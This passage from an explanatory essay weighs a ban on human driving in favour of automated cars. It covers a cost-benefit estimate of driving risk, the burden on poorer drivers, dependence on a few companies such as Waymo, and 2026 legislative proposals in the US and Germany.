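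The official value of a life can be used to put a rough price on the pleasure of driving. Suppose half the people who die on American roads are someone other than the driver who caused the crash. Each of the country's 260 million drivers then has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of killing someone else in a year. Switching to a car that is 80% safer would remove most of that risk, a benefit worth about $800 a year per driver, and perhaps twice that with injuries included. Many enthusiasts would gladly pay that much to keep driving, so a government that relied on cost-benefit analysis might charge them a fee instead of banning them from driving. Someone who shares Keating's view that avoiding serious harm comes before providing most benefits would object that the fee can't compensate a pedestrian who is killed.

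### Poorer drivers

A ban would fall hardest on people who can't afford a new car. Bhargava and Berkey answer that the duty they propose applies only to people who can switch at a modest cost, and that used cars would stay legal during the transition. But a ban on new ordinary cars would eventually end the supply of cheap used ones. If used automated cars still needed expensive sensors and repairs then, poorer people would pay more or travel less. A government that imposed the ban would have to subsidise their travel to keep the cost of saving lives from falling on those least able to pay it.

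Automated taxis might also help people who can't afford a car. O'Malley (2026) argues in *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* that the technology will reduce inequality in transport. That depends on fares falling well below today's.

### Depending on a few companies

When California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, Waymo also stopped using freeways elsewhere. Its customers could still take another car. If nobody was allowed to drive, a fault in a dominant company's software might lead to a similar ban that closed the freeways to everyone. The company could also raise its prices.

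One reply is that drivers already depend on others. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* points out that they rely on the people who make cars, refine fuel and maintain roads, and must follow many rules. But an ordinary car still runs after its maker goes bankrupt, and cars from different makers rarely all fail on the same day. The German commission also worried that people would lose skills they no longer practised, which would make the dependence hard to reverse. A country considering a ban could reduce the danger by requiring several independent systems and keeping a reserve of trained drivers for emergencies.

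### What legislators have proposed

In 2026, American politicians proposed bans on automated vehicles rather than on human driving. Senator Josh Hawley wants to ban automated vehicles outright, according to R Street Institute's *Self-Driving Cars Becoming Unstoppable*. A Colorado bill would in effect ban driverless commercial trucks, according to Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks*. California's governor vetoed similar bills in 2023 and 2024. Reason Foundation found no state with such a ban in its statutes and about three dozen that explicitly allow companies to test or use driverless trucks. In Washington, DC, a revised bill would limit each operator to 200 automated vehicles and let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively, according to Rogers (2026), *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*.

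Other new rules regulate automated cars without restricting human drivers. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles in Texas* (2026) describes a Texas law that sets safety rules for automated vehicles. A German law lets automated cars operate if they have a system for preventing accidents, but doesn't require anyone to use them. Germany's constitution may even protect a right to drive, according to CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020).

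The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would create national rules for automated cars. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Congress' belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries* (2026) promotes it as a way to save more than 30,000 lives a year. Saving that many would require nearly universal adoption of cars that hardly ever kill anyone, and the bill would not force anyone to give up driving. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, it would require that passengers be able to make the car stop safely so they can get out.
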